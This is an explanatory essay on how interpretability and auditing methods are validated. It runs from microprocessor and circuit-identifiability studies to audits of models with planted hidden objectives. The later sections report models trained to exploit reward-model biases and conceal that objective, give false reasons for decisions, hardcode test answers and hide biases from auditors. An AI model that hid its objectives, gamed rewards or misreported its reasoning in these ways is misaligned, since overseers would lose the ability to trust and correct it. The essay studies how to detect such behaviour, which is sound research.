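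## Why does full access to a network not supply the ground truth?

Doctors needed autopsies because they could not examine the brain tissue of living patients. Interpretability researchers who have a network's weights (the numbers set by training) can record every activation, copy the network exactly, switch off any part, and rerun the same prompt as often as they like. A pathologist cannot remove a patient's plaques and replay the last ten years to see whether the dementia still develops.

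A pathologist knows what to look for. Plaques and tangles are visible under a microscope, and the profession has agreed on how many plaques count as "moderate". Interpretability researchers have no comparable sign to look for. Nobody has established which pattern of activations would show that a model was planning to deceive someone, or that a set of parts was the circuit for refusing requests. Researchers can measure anything in a network, but they still have to work out what the measurements would look like if a claim were true.

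### A microprocessor with nothing hidden

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested how much complete access to a system reveals. They applied standard neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, the chip in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari games console. An earlier team had photographed the chip under a microscope and reconstructed its wiring, so a simulator could reproduce the state of all 3,510 transistors at every moment. Jonas and Kording treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's "behaviours".

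Engineers understand this chip completely. It reads an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out, for example by adding the numbers in two small stores called registers. Its transistors form logic gates, which form larger parts such as adders. A successful analysis would have recovered some of this.

Jonas and Kording fixed a chip's transistors in the "on" state, one at a time, and checked whether each of three games still drew its first frame. Fixing any of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, and fixing any of 186 others stopped only one. No transistor is specialised for a game. Each of the 186 does a small job, such as part of an addition, that one game happened to need while starting up. The experiment correctly showed that each was necessary for that game under those conditions, but a researcher who knew nothing about the chip might have wrongly concluded that some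 were "Donkey Kong transistors".

Other methods had similar problems. Some transistors' switching rates varied with the brightness of the last pixel drawn, but none of the five that Jonas and Kording displayed was directly involved in setting that brightness. A statistical method for tracing influence found some real connections between parts of the chip and missed others. Another method condensed the activity of all the transistors into six signals. Some of these closely matched the chip's clock and its switching between reading and writing memory, but the matches explained little about how the chip computes.

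Jonas and Kording could tell the sound results from the misleading ones only because they already knew how the chip worked. Interpretability researchers use similar methods when they switch off parts of a network or look for the inputs that activate a neuron. The comparison has limits, since people designed the chip, whereas a network's structure comes from training. Jonas and Kording also used mostly classic methods and simulated only the start of each game.

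Jonas and Kording thought their results would have been clearer if they could have made the chip repeat a single operation, or if they had known to search for adders. Interpretability researchers can often get a network to do something like repeat an operation by choosing prompts carefully. Knowing what to search for is harder, because nobody has a list of a trained network's parts. Jonas and Kording also recommended testing methods on systems whose workings are known, and interpretability researchers now build models with known mechanisms for this purpose.

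### Several explanations can fit

A researcher who finds a circuit that reproduces a network's behaviour perfectly can conclude that the network works that way only if no other explanation does equally well, which is the problem of identifiability.

Méloux and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested this on networks small enough to list every candidate explanation. The networks had learned simple logical functions such as XOR, which gives 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. A network could compute XOR by checking that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. It could instead check whether the first input is 1 and the second 0, or the reverse. Both procedures give the same answer for all four possible inputs, so we can't tell from the outputs which one a network uses.

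Méloux and colleagues tried two common strategies for explaining a network by looking inside it, and neither led to a single answer. In the first, a researcher finds a part of the network, called a circuit, that reproduces the behaviour and then works out what it computes. More than one circuit reproduced the behaviour, and a single circuit could have more than one interpretation. In the second, the researcher starts with a possible algorithm and searches for places in the network whose states match its steps, even when someone changes those states. Several algorithms matched the same network, and one algorithm could match it in several places.

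Preferring the simplest explanation does not always narrow the choice to one. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper on false discoveries in the field, reports that many incompatible circuits remained in these experiments even among those that were accurate and as small as possible. Nobody can list every explanation of a large language model, so the number of competing explanations is unknown. A researcher who has found one good circuit in a large model has usually not looked for others.

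Interventions can help distinguish between competing explanations of a network. *Poking and Editing the Circuits*, a blog post, describes an experiment on an XOR network with two hidden layers of two neurons each. Two of its subcircuits matched the full network about equally well, even on noisy and unusual inputs. The experimenters then changed the values of the neurons that each subcircuit shared with the full network, staying within the normal range, and compared the effects on the output. One subcircuit predicted the full network's response slightly better than the other.

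They also changed neurons outside the subcircuits, which should have made no difference if the subcircuits were complete explanations. Changes within the normal range had little effect, but extreme values altered the output enough that every subcircuit failed. Such values may never occur in ordinary use, so this failure does not prove that the better subcircuit is wrong about normal operation. But it shows that the choice of interventions affects which explanations pass.

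### Too little evidence, or too many causes

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes two reasons why several explanations may fit. One is *underspecification*, where there is too little evidence to choose between them. Joshi and colleagues give the example of a feature that researchers label "honesty". If the honest answers in the researchers' examples are also more formal, "formality" fits the data just as well.

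Sparse autoencoders have a similar problem, because more than one dictionary of features can reconstruct the same activations. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, cite an experiment by Leask and colleagues that compared autoencoders of different sizes trained on the same model. About a third of the larger autoencoder's features were missing from the smaller one, and some of the larger one's features could be broken down into combinations of the smaller one's. It is therefore risky to treat either dictionary as the list of concepts the model actually uses.

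Researchers can reduce underspecification by allowing only simple explanations or by collecting examples that distinguish between the rival labels, such as honest answers in casual language.

The other reason is *overdetermination*, where the network itself contains several mechanisms, each enough to produce the behaviour. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example. A network receives an input X of 0 or 1 and copies it to two internal parts, A and B. The output is 1 if either part is 1. A researcher proposes a circuit and tests it by setting everything outside the circuit to 0.

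| Test | Full network | Circuit with A only | Circuit with B only | Circuit with A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| X = 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| X = 0, with A forced to 1 | 1 | 1 | **0** | 1 |
| X = 0, with B forced to 1 | 1 | **0** | 1 | 1 |

All three circuits pass the first two tests. A and B tie for smallest, and no general preference for simplicity can choose between them because the two parts are interchangeable. Only the last two tests, which force one part to a value it would not otherwise have, show that both parts belong in the explanation.

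Switching off one part at a time would have been misleading here. If only A is off, B still produces the right output, so A seems not to matter, and B seems not to matter for the same reason. The same difficulty arose with the hypothetical woman whose brain contained three diseases. No one could rerun her life without one of them, but a researcher can rerun a network without A. Full access is therefore an advantage, provided that the researcher knows which interventions to try. That was easy with two parts, but in a large network some backup pathways may become active only in certain contexts, and finding the interventions that reveal them is an unsolved problem.

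### Explanations of random networks

The "dead salmon" in the paper's title comes from a 2009 experiment. Researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and analysed the scans with methods common at the time. Some spots in its brain seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures. The analysis had tested many spots without correcting for the number of tests. If a researcher tests 10,000 spots where nothing is happening and uses the usual 5% threshold, about 500 will look significant by chance.

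Interpretability methods can produce similar results on trained networks and on networks that have learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* collects examples in which researchers replaced a network's weights with random numbers and still obtained plausible explanations. The methods included probes, sparse autoencoders, circuit discovery and maps of which parts of an input matter most.

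Chance is only part of the reason. Random layers scramble the input but do not erase it, so a probe can still detect which words were in a film review and use them to predict whether it was positive. The probe's accuracy is real, but the network itself has not computed whether the review was positive.

The paper separates four kinds of failure, which need different remedies.

| Failure | What goes wrong | Main remedy |
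|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | The result depends on the sample, the random seed or the settings, or on chance findings among many tests | Repeat the analysis, correct for the number of tests and report the uncertainty |
| Misspecification | Even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits the network poorly | Report the remaining error and consider other kinds of explanation |
| Non-identifiability | Several incompatible explanations fit equally well | Restrict the explanations or add interventions, and report all those that remain |
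| Mismatch with the claim | The researcher measured one thing and made a claim about another | Compare with suitable random networks, or make a weaker claim |

Comparison with random networks works as follows. A researcher applies a method to the trained network and records a score, such as a probe's accuracy. The researcher then makes many copies of the network with randomised weights, applies the same method to each, and counts how many score at least as well. With B random copies:

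p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as well) ÷ (B + 1)

A small p means a random network would rarely give a result this good. With 20 copies, the smallest possible p is 1/21, or about 0.048, just below the usual threshold of 0.05.

The paper tried this on BERT, an early language model, with 100 random copies. Probes trained to recognise whether film reviews were positive or negative did much better than guessing at every layer of the real model. But the test could not distinguish their accuracy at any layer from that of probes on the random copies. Probes for parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, beat those on the random copies only in the middle layers.

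In a third experiment, probes used activations from a small model, Pythia-160M, to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. This time the random copies kept the trained model's word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words before the first layer. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in location. This fell to about 38% after the random layers but rose slightly after the trained ones. By the final layers, the real model was clearly better than the random copies, so it had learned something about geography beyond what was in the embeddings. Comparing it only with guessing would have made its layers' contribution look much larger.

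A probe can fail such a test even when the information is present. Much of the information about parts of speech was available at every layer, but outside the middle layers the probes could not show that the model had added to it. The sentiment probes used only 1,000 sentences and might have found a difference with more data. What the test measures also depends on how much of the network is randomised. Randomising everything tests whether training made any difference, while keeping the embeddings tests whether the later layers added anything.

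The paper calls passing this test "a low bar". A pass shows only that the method would be unlikely to give such a good result on an untrained network of the same design. The model may still not use the information, the researcher may have given it the wrong name, or another explanation may fit. In the two-part network above, the circuit with only A and the circuit with only B could both beat random networks, even though each is incomplete.

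A random network is also an easy negative control, like the young, healthy people scanned in the florbetapir trial. A harder test would use a trained network that behaves the same way for a different reason, but researchers seldom know whether they have one.

Even the scores used to compare explanations may need testing. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, imagine a neuron that responds to pets. A researcher shows it pictures of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and it activates only on the dogs and the cat. A common way to check a label is to show people only the pictures that activated the neuron and ask whether the label fits. "Animal" would then score as well as "pet", because all three pictures show animals. If the researcher instead checks only whether pictures that match the label activate the neuron, "dog" also gets a perfect score.

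A better measure divides the number of pictures that both match the label and activate the neuron by the number that do at least one. "Pet" scores 3 out of 3, "dog" 2 out of 3 and "animal" 3 out of 6. Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 measures by making correct labels too narrow or too broad and checking whether the score fell. Only five passed both tests. The AUC was not one of them, because if a concept is rare, removing half of its labels barely changes how the remaining examples rank against everything else. As with random networks, a measure that passes these tests may still be unreliable in other ways.

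### The causal ladder

Some of these mistakes come from using one kind of evidence to answer another kind of question. Joshi and colleagues sort the questions using computer scientist Judea Pearl's causal ladder, which has three rungs: association, intervention and counterfactual. Evidence from one rung does not by itself support a claim on a higher one. They illustrate the ladder with refusal, including a case where a user has "jailbroken" the model, or tricked it into answering a request it should have refused.

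| Rung | Question | What the answer supports | What it does not support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Do certain activations predict refusal? | Refusal is decodable from this layer | This layer computes refusal |
| Intervention | Does changing the activations change how often the model refuses? | Changing them here affects refusal under the conditions tested | This is the refusal mechanism, or the effect will hold for new jailbreaks |
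| Counterfactual | For this jailbroken prompt, what change would have made the model refuse? | This change would have caused refusal on this run | The same change would work on other prompts |

Let h stand for the activations at one layer. The first question is whether knowing h changes the probability of refusal, meaning that p(refusal | h) differs from p(refusal). The second is whether changing h changes that probability. This is written p(refusal | do(h := h′)), where "do" means that the researcher sets the activations to a new value h′ instead of just observing them. The answers can differ. For example, an earlier layer might detect violent words and affect both h and the refusal through separate routes. Then h would predict refusal very well, but changing it would have no effect on refusal.

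Full access seems to help most with the third rung, because a researcher can run the same prompt again with one activation changed. But the important questions are often phrased in human terms, such as whether the model would have refused if it had recognised the request as dangerous. To answer that, the researcher must know which change to the activations amounts to recognising danger and what else should stay the same, and rerunning the model cannot settle either point. Joshi and colleagues leave open the question of when patching activations gives a true counterfactual answer in language models.

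Their pilot audit of published claims found that the wording was one rung higher than the evidence supported in 41% of claims, and two rungs higher in 12%. Typically, a paper reported a patching experiment, which is an intervention, using phrases such as "encodes" or "the circuit". Many researchers, though, use "encodes" informally to mean "is decodable from". The gap was as common in the body of papers as in abstracts, so lack of space does not explain it. Papers on circuit discovery had the highest average rate, at 64%.

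Lin and Liu make a related complaint that "Validation is not identification." A researcher may show that patching a component has a large effect and treat this as proof that the component is the mechanism. That conclusion needs further assumptions, such as that the patch did not activate a pathway the model does not normally use. In one experiment they describe, patching what looked like the right direction in a model's activations changed its behaviour as expected, but so did activating a direction at right angles to it, so the effect could not show that the first direction was special.

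Lin and Liu examined ten well-known interpretability papers and found that none had a section setting out such assumptions, although six discussed them in part. They chose the papers deliberately, and only one person graded them. In a second audit, two people graded 30 papers and again found no such section, but they worked from titles, abstracts and publication details, so they could easily have missed one in the main text. These counts are weak evidence about the field. The case for stating assumptions does not depend on them, because readers cannot judge a causal claim without knowing its assumptions.

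### Right for a stated purpose

One reply to all this is that an explanation need not be the only correct one, as long as it is right for a stated purpose. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* accepts this, but asks researchers to state the purpose precisely. They must choose the questions that the explanation should answer, the kinds of explanation they will allow, and a way to measure wrong answers. The error of an explanation e is then:

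L(e) = average over questions q of D(network's answer to q, e's answer to q)

where D measures how far apart the two answers are. Once a researcher has fixed these choices, it is a matter of fact which explanations have the smallest error. If there is only one, the evidence can in principle identify it. If there are several, the researcher should report them all.

Autopsy criteria worked similarly. The threshold was partly a convention, but once it was set, a laboratory could be right or wrong about whether a particular brain met it.

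In the two-part network, a researcher who wants only to predict the output can use the circuit with A, the circuit with B or the circuit with both, and should report that either part is sufficient. But if the purpose is to stop the behaviour, the circuit with only A is a bad guide, because switching off A leaves the output unchanged. A narrower purpose makes the differences between rival explanations matter less, but it does not reduce the number of rivals, because any explanation that answers all the questions perfectly also answers a smaller set of them perfectly.

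Some researchers reject this view and hold that each network implements one particular algorithm, which interpretability research should aim to discover. They still need evidence that singles out that algorithm, so they face the same identifiability problem.

The reply is weakest when the purpose involves untested situations. Joshi and colleagues raise this objection to pragmatic interpretability, which judges methods by their success on practical tasks. They argue that success on one task justifies trust elsewhere only if it rules out explanations that would work equally well on that task but fail in the new setting. They cite probes built on sparse autoencoder features, which have failed when the data changed. Many safety questions also involve untested situations. A developer who wants to know whether a model will refuse dangerous requests after release needs an explanation that holds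 for jailbreaks nobody has invented yet, and two circuits that give the same results on every existing prompt may differ on those.

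## What do tests on models with a planted answer show?

When nobody knows what a trained network is doing, researchers can build another and choose what it does. They then apply an interpretability method to it, or give it to investigators who haven't been told the answer, and score the findings against what they planted. Researchers call such a network a *model organism*, after the mice and fruit flies that biologists study in place of people.

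Some researchers plant a mechanism, so they know which part of the network carries out each step. Others use training to plant only a behaviour, such as flattering users, without specifying how the network produces it.

### Planted mechanisms

Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) wrote Tracr, a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. One of their programs calculates what share of the letters so far in a string are "x". It marks each letter as an x or not, then averages the marks. Tracr turns each step into a block of the network and assigns the blocks to layers. Each variable gets its own directions in the activations, which nothing else uses, so anyone can look up where the network keeps the marks and check whether an interpretability method finds them.

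Trained networks are much less tidy and often pack many features into fewer dimensions. To imitate this, Lindner and colleagues squeezed the compiled networks into smaller spaces, with a penalty for departing from the original activations. The letter-counting network still worked with 6 dimensions instead of 14. A network that sorted numbers also kept almost perfect accuracy, but the average similarity between its activations and the original's fell to about 0.8, where 1 is a perfect match. The original recorded each number's place in the sorted list by switching on one of several slots, whereas the compressed network seemed to record it as the size of a single value. The program still described the network's outputs, but it no longer described exactly how the network computed them.

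Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *INTERPBENCH*, sought a middle ground between compiled networks, in which most weights and activations are zero, and ordinary ones, whose true circuits nobody knows. Researchers had often compared circuit-finding methods using a circuit worked out by hand in GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. That circuit was an imperfect reference standard, because when Gupta and colleagues intervened on each part of GPT-2, some parts outside the circuit affected the output more than some parts inside it.

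Their solution was to train an ordinary-looking network to follow a known program. They assigned each step of the program to a part of the network and enforced the assignment by swapping values between runs. In the letter-counting program, the answer is 0.5 at the end of "xxac" and 0.25 at the end of "xaac". Running the program on the first string with the marks from the second changes the answer to 0.25. Training pushes the network to give the same answer when someone makes the matching swap in the part assigned to marking.

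In an earlier version of this training, parts of the network with no assigned step could still help compute the output, because the training never swapped their values. Gupta and colleagues swapped those values too, and penalised the network if its output changed. Their collection has 86 networks, 85 of which follow Tracr programs.

A method could find every circuit in Tracr's networks and still do worse on InterpBench's. In Tracr's compiled networks, the unneeded parts contain zeros, so any part that changes the output when switched off must belong to the circuit. In an InterpBench network, the unneeded parts are active and may add a constant amount to the output. The method then needs a cut-off for how large an effect must be to count, and that cut-off can be wrong. Gupta and colleagues' own comparison suggests that their circuits are harder to find than Tracr's. Testing a method only on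 compiled networks therefore risks the same spectrum bias as testing a scan only on clear cases.

Because every connection in these networks is either in the circuit or outside it, researchers can fill both columns of the accuracy table and calculate an AUC. Gupta and colleagues did this for five methods on 16 networks. ACDC, which removes connections and checks how much the output changes, did clearly better than subnetwork probing, which learns which parts to keep. A randomly chosen ACDC score would beat a randomly chosen subnetwork probing score about 74% of the time. An earlier comparison, on a few tasks with circuits mostly found by hand, had shown no clear difference between the two methods.

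Some of ACDC's lead may come from how the team made the networks. Their gradients, which measure how much the output responds to a slight change, were very small, perhaps because the team trained the networks until they were perfect. That would handicap methods that rely on gradients, although one such method did about as well as ACDC.

Even a planted circuit is certain only for the kinds of intervention used to plant it. Replacing values outside the circuits with averages or values from other inputs had almost no effect, but setting them to zero sometimes had a large effect. In one network, zeroing a typical part outside the circuit changed the output 75% of the time. Gupta and colleagues accept that their circuits may be "not entirely true", though many researchers distrust zeroing because it can push a network into states it never reaches in use.

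The networks are also tiny, and each runs a single algorithm. A method that works on them may still fail on a large language model, though it is unlikely to work there if it fails on these simpler networks. Lindner and colleagues call tests on compiled networks "a minimum bar rather than a full validation".

### Planted rules

In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) asked whether looking inside a language model helps anyone predict its decisions. They trained 720 copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, each on a planted yes-or-no rule that depended on only one to four of the ten facts the model read. In one scenario, the facts described an AI system's situation, such as how risky a request was and whether logging was on. One rule for this scenario led to "yes" when oversight was low, logging was off and the risk score was above 70.

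A third of the models also learned to give the true reason after each answer. Another third learned to give a false reason, citing facts that the rule didn't use, and the rest learned only to answer. These differences matter because a tool can seem to uncover hidden information that the model would have given if asked.

Zhong and colleagues express the point as a limit on what a tool can add. Let D be the decisions already observed, V the model's explanation, W the tool's output, X a new case and Y the model's answer to it. Then:

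gain in the best achievable accuracy from W ≤ √(½ × I(Y; W | D, V, X))

where I is the information that W adds about Y for someone who already has D, V and X. If the model has already explained its whole rule truthfully, the tool has nothing to add and the gain is zero.

In each investigation, a language model received ten of the trained model's decisions, plus one tool's output on those cases, and proposed a rule. A second language model used that rule to predict the trained model's answers in 90 other cases. The table gives the share of predictions that matched.

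| Information besides the ten decisions | No explanation | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Gradients | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Logit lens | 74.6% | 72.8% | 75.5% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

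Plain questioning worked best when the model had learned to explain itself truthfully, but did slightly worse than no extra information when the model had learned to give false reasons. When the model gave false reasons or no explanation, gradients and relevance patching (a refinement of the gradient method) raised accuracy by about 3 to 5 percentage points. Sparse autoencoders, circuit tracing and the logit lens, which decodes a middle layer as if it were the last, gave no reliable benefit.

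The team then compared what the tools' scores depended on. With relevance patching, more than half of the variation in scores depended on whether a fact mattered to the planted rule. With the logit lens, only about 2% of the variation depended on that, and 47% depended on which fact it was. A model deciding whether to buy a car may have information about the colour even if colour doesn't affect its decision, and the logit lens mostly picked up information the model had, whether or not the model used it.

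Relevance patching was better at identifying the facts in a rule than at predicting decisions, because ten examples rarely reveal an exact threshold such as 70. For rules that used four facts, no tool raised prediction accuracy much above 60%.

The gains look smaller when compared with the results of a simple program that had no access to the models' internals. It generated decision trees that fitted the ten examples and took a majority vote among them. On models with false explanations it scored 78.5%, almost the same as relevance patching, and on the other models it was 2 to 3 points behind. The program considered only rules of the right form. Knowing the form of the answer therefore helped nearly as much as the best available method for looking inside the model, but somebody auditing a real model would not know that form.

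Sparse autoencoders trained on these particular models could give a clearer signal than the ready-made ones the team used. But when Zhong and colleagues had an AI agent spend about 25 hours trying 78 variations on the methods, accuracy rose by only another 1 to 2 points.

### A hidden objective

Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes a blind game in which people tried to find planted behaviour. Chatbots learn partly from a reward model, a second model that imitates human judges by scoring the chatbot's answers. Anthropic invented 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, such as giving high scores to any recipe that contains chocolate. It trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on documents that presented these errors as real, then trained it to exploit 47 of them.

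The other five served as a check, and the trained model exploited those too, although nobody had trained it to. The only thing the 52 behaviours had in common was that they were all supposed to earn high scores, so Anthropic concluded that the model had acquired a general objective of scoring well with reward models. Further training stopped the model from disclosing this objective.

Four teams of researchers then investigated the model without knowing how Anthropic had trained it. After a period of open exploration, they received one example of its odd behaviour and had to explain the cause and list other behaviours with the same cause. The teams had different levels of access to the model and its training data. The three teams that could search the training data found the objective, and the fourth, which could not search it, did not.

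The fastest success took one researcher 90 minutes. The team gave the model a prompt about an AI "with potentially concerning behaviors", looked through the active sparse autoencoder features, and found one linked to training documents about reward-model errors. Anthropic later found the documents just as well by entering the same words into an ordinary semantic search of the training data, so the success may not show, as it seemed to, that the tool had extracted concealed knowledge from the model.

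The sparse autoencoder did have an advantage in another case. Searching the training data for a chocolate omelette recipe finds only more recipes. But while the model was writing such a recipe, features about reward-model errors were active alongside those about cooking. Anthropic reports that switching these features on and off showed that they caused the model to add the chocolate. A search of the training data could not have provided this evidence that the model used the features as well as having them.

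Anthropic advises against drawing strong conclusions from how the four teams compared. The team without access to the training data may have failed for some reason other than that lack of access, and a small set of training documents may not explain a real model's faults.

### Fifty-six models and an automated investigator

A team can play such a game only once, because afterwards it knows the answer. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) replaced the human teams with an AI investigator, which starts each game without memory of earlier ones, and used 56 target models instead of one.

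Each target is a version of Llama 3.3 70B, a language model from Meta, with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattery, show up in almost any conversation, but others appear only in certain contexts. For example, one model gives only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic, and another subtly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions.

The team planted every behaviour in two ways. Some models learned from conversations that demonstrated it, and others from 40,000 invented documents that described it. The team also used two methods to train the models not to confess, so each behaviour appears in four models. Sheshadri and colleagues report that before this training, models that had learned from documents confessed in response to about 51% of test prompts, while models that had learned from conversations confessed in response to about 9%. The stronger method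 cut these rates to about 2% and 1%.

The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the target. In 12 of the 13 configurations it also had one extra tool. At the end it made up to ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them described the planted behaviour. It investigated every model 16 times in each configuration. These are some of the results across all 56 models:

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
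|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a helper model writing prompts | 58.0% |
| User sampling, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with a helper | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Honesty steering | 22.3% |

The three best tools use only the text going into and out of the model, not its internals. Text completion drops the chat format and has the model continue a piece of raw text. User sampling has it write the user's next message instead of its own reply, and prefilling supplies the first words of its answer. User sampling exposed the favouritism towards Anthropic, for example, because the model wrote messages from users who claimed to work there. The investigator could then make the same claim and compare the feedback. With user sampling, the investigator succeeded in 15 of 16 attempts on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another,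 whereas no interpretability tool helped.

Five configurations used interpretability tools on the model's internals. These tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession. The rate stayed at about 34% on models that had the same weaker training but had learned from conversations. In both groups with the stronger training, the tools lowered the rate by an average of 3 to 4 percentage points. A researcher who tested only some of these groups could therefore have concluded that interpretability tools help or that they hurt, depending on the groups chosen.

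The clearest success for a sparse autoencoder involved a model with a hidden bias against regulating AI. In 16 attempts, the investigator found the bias once using chat alone, eight times with the autoencoder, and 14 times with an activation oracle. But this model was one of 12 that the team had used while developing its tools, so the test favoured those tools, much as choosing a cut-off after seeing the autopsies favours the cut-off.

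### From a tool's signal to the right answer

Sheshadri and colleagues also checked whether each tool's output, on its own, contained enough information to identify the behaviour. Tools that did well on this check often failed to help the investigator, a mismatch the team calls the "tool-to-agent gap".

Sometimes the investigator hardly used the tool. In two-thirds of the runs that offered text completion, the investigator never tried it. When a helper model automatically ran many varied prompts, text completion became the most successful technique.

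Other tools misled investigators. Honesty steering adds a direction to the model's activations that is meant to make its answers more honest, but the steered models often confessed to faults they did not have, and investigators spent time on these false confessions. Petri, which runs its own automated conversations with the target, helped with some behaviours. But investigators who read its summaries questioned the model only about a third as often and missed things that ordinary chat would have found.

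In other cases the investigator had the right evidence but misread it. One target cheated on programming problems by writing the expected test answers into its code. The sparse autoencoder picked out features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, yet the investigator kept asking general questions about code. Another model became steadily more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. Petri's summaries described this pattern directly, but the investigator attributed it to flattery.

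This gap is partly due to Claude Haiku 4.5, and a stronger investigator might make better use of the same output. Similarly, readers of the same tau scans differed widely in specificity, so a tool's accuracy has to be measured together with whoever interprets its results.

AuditBench's success rates resemble sensitivity, but the benchmark doesn't measure anything like specificity. All 56 models have a hidden behaviour, and the investigator is told to find it, so the benchmark cannot show how often an investigator would report a hidden behaviour in a model that has none. The false confessions under honesty steering suggest that this could happen often. The investigator also gets ten guesses per run, which makes success easier than if it had to commit to one conclusion.

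### Reading the objective from activations

In the 2025 game, success depended on finding the documents that planted the objective. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the same model to test whether a natural language autoencoder (NLA), which turns activations into text, could reveal the objective without those documents. The auditor this time was Claude Sonnet 4.6. With an NLA and no training data, it identified the objective in 12% to 15% of attempts, according to Anthropic. Without the NLA, it succeeded in less than 3%, even with other interpretability tools.

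In a typical success, the auditor got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, then read the NLA's descriptions of the model's activations during its answer. Some descriptions called the behaviour a known reward-model bias. The NLA could not have learned that phrase from the text used to train it, which contained none of the planted documents. But it started as a copy of the audited model, so it began with whatever that model had learned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues interpret the result as drawing out knowledge the model already had.

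Knowing the answer helped the researchers choose which layer to read activations from. They used one where earlier work had located a feature for reward-model bias. NLAs trained on a later layer mentioned particular quirks but not reward models, and an auditor without that earlier work would not know which layer to choose. The team also changed the grading rules to give more credit for evidence from a model's internals, after finding that the old rules undervalued it. The change is reasonable, but it favours the kind of tool being tested.

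The NLA helped by connecting a quirk to its cause. It did not significantly increase the number of quirks the auditor found, and it did not help when the auditor's search was limited to the part of the training data that contained the planted documents, because search alone worked well there.

A success rate of 15% is a large improvement on 3%, but an audit that finds nothing is still weak evidence that a model has no hidden objective of this kind. Suppose an auditor puts the chance of such an objective at 50%, and the method never raises a false alarm. One attempt that finds nothing lowers the probability only to 46%. Repeated attempts would lower it further, unless they all failed for the same reason, such as reading the wrong layer.

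### Knowing the behaviour but not the mechanism

Planting a behaviour tells researchers what they trained the model to do. It does not tell them how the network does it.

| Test | What researchers know in advance | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Tracr | The program, and where each step takes place | Nothing about the mechanism |
| InterpBench | Which part carries out each step, under the interventions used in training | Possible effects of other parts under different interventions |
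| Pando | The rule that links the ten facts to the answer | How the network applies the rule |
| Auditing game and AuditBench | The training data, and the behaviour that followed | How the network produces the behaviour |

Zhong and colleagues do not claim that their models store the rules as decision trees. A network could check the three facts in any order, or combine them in a way no programmer would choose, and still give the same answers. The compressed sorting network changed its method even though its training penalised departures from the original. Models with planted behaviours are trained without such a penalty, so their mechanisms can vary even more.

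*The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) compared several ways of training the same quirk into a model. The resulting models showed the quirk equally strongly, but activation oracles were much better at revealing it in some than in others. The training method must have changed something inside the models that their behaviour did not show. For the most part, no method made models consistently easier or harder to read across different quirks, tools and types of model. A tool's score on one planted model therefore depends partly on the method used to plant the behaviour.

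Planting a behaviour can also change more of the model than researchers intend. *How to train your model organism* (2026) argues that a good test model should show the target behaviour reliably and otherwise remain as capable as the original model. It says the paper on Anthropic's auditing game reported only how often the behaviour appeared, and did not measure whether the model's knowledge, chat ability, written reasoning or activations had stayed normal. If training leaves unusual traces in the activations, a tool may detect those traces instead of the behaviour. Partly for this reason, it is unclear whether a tool that helps with planted behaviour would help as much with behaviour that arose naturally, as *Would this change your answer?* (2026) points out.

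Because nobody planted a mechanism, these models can test only some interpretability claims. If an investigator uses a tool and concludes that a model flatters its users, they can confirm it from the training records. But the records can't show whether a particular circuit produces the flattery. To test that, a researcher has to intervene on the network and rule out rival explanations, as with any other model. Even in Anthropic's game, the objective is the company's explanation, inferred from behaviour, of what the model learned from its training documents and responses. The five held-out errors are good evidence for that explanation.

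So far, researchers can check a claim about mechanism against a known answer only in networks much smaller and simpler than the ones they want to understand. In larger models, they can plant a behaviour and test whether a tool helps someone find it, but this doesn't test whether the tool's explanation of how the model works is correct.

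## Do those results carry over to behaviour nobody planted?

A planted behaviour may be easier to detect than one that arises in ordinary training. Researchers usually plant it at the end of training, using examples that all concern one subject, while ordinary training covers a huge range of subjects. The narrow training may leave a stronger trace in the activations. If it does, tests on planted behaviour have the same spectrum bias as a scan trial that recruits mainly people with advanced disease.

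### How strong is the trace?

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found readable traces of planted behaviour in 33 models (*Narrow finetuning leaves clearly readable traces in activation differences*). Some of the models had learned false facts from invented documents, and others gave dangerous advice or played a game of hiding a secret word. The team fed 10,000 passages of unrelated web text to each model and to its version from before the planting, then averaged the difference between their activations over the first few words of each passage. For a model trained on false facts about baking, this average difference translated into words such as "culinary". When the team added it to the model's activations and asked for a joke about a barista, the model wrote about baking a cake.

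An AI investigator given these results and allowed five prompts to the models identified the general subject of the training in 91% of cases, compared with 39% for an investigator that had 50 prompts but not the results. The same method found little or no trace of ordinary chat training. Minder and colleagues suspect that the traces it does find come from overfitting. If every training example is about baking, a model can do better on all of them by representing baking constantly, even when the text is about something else.

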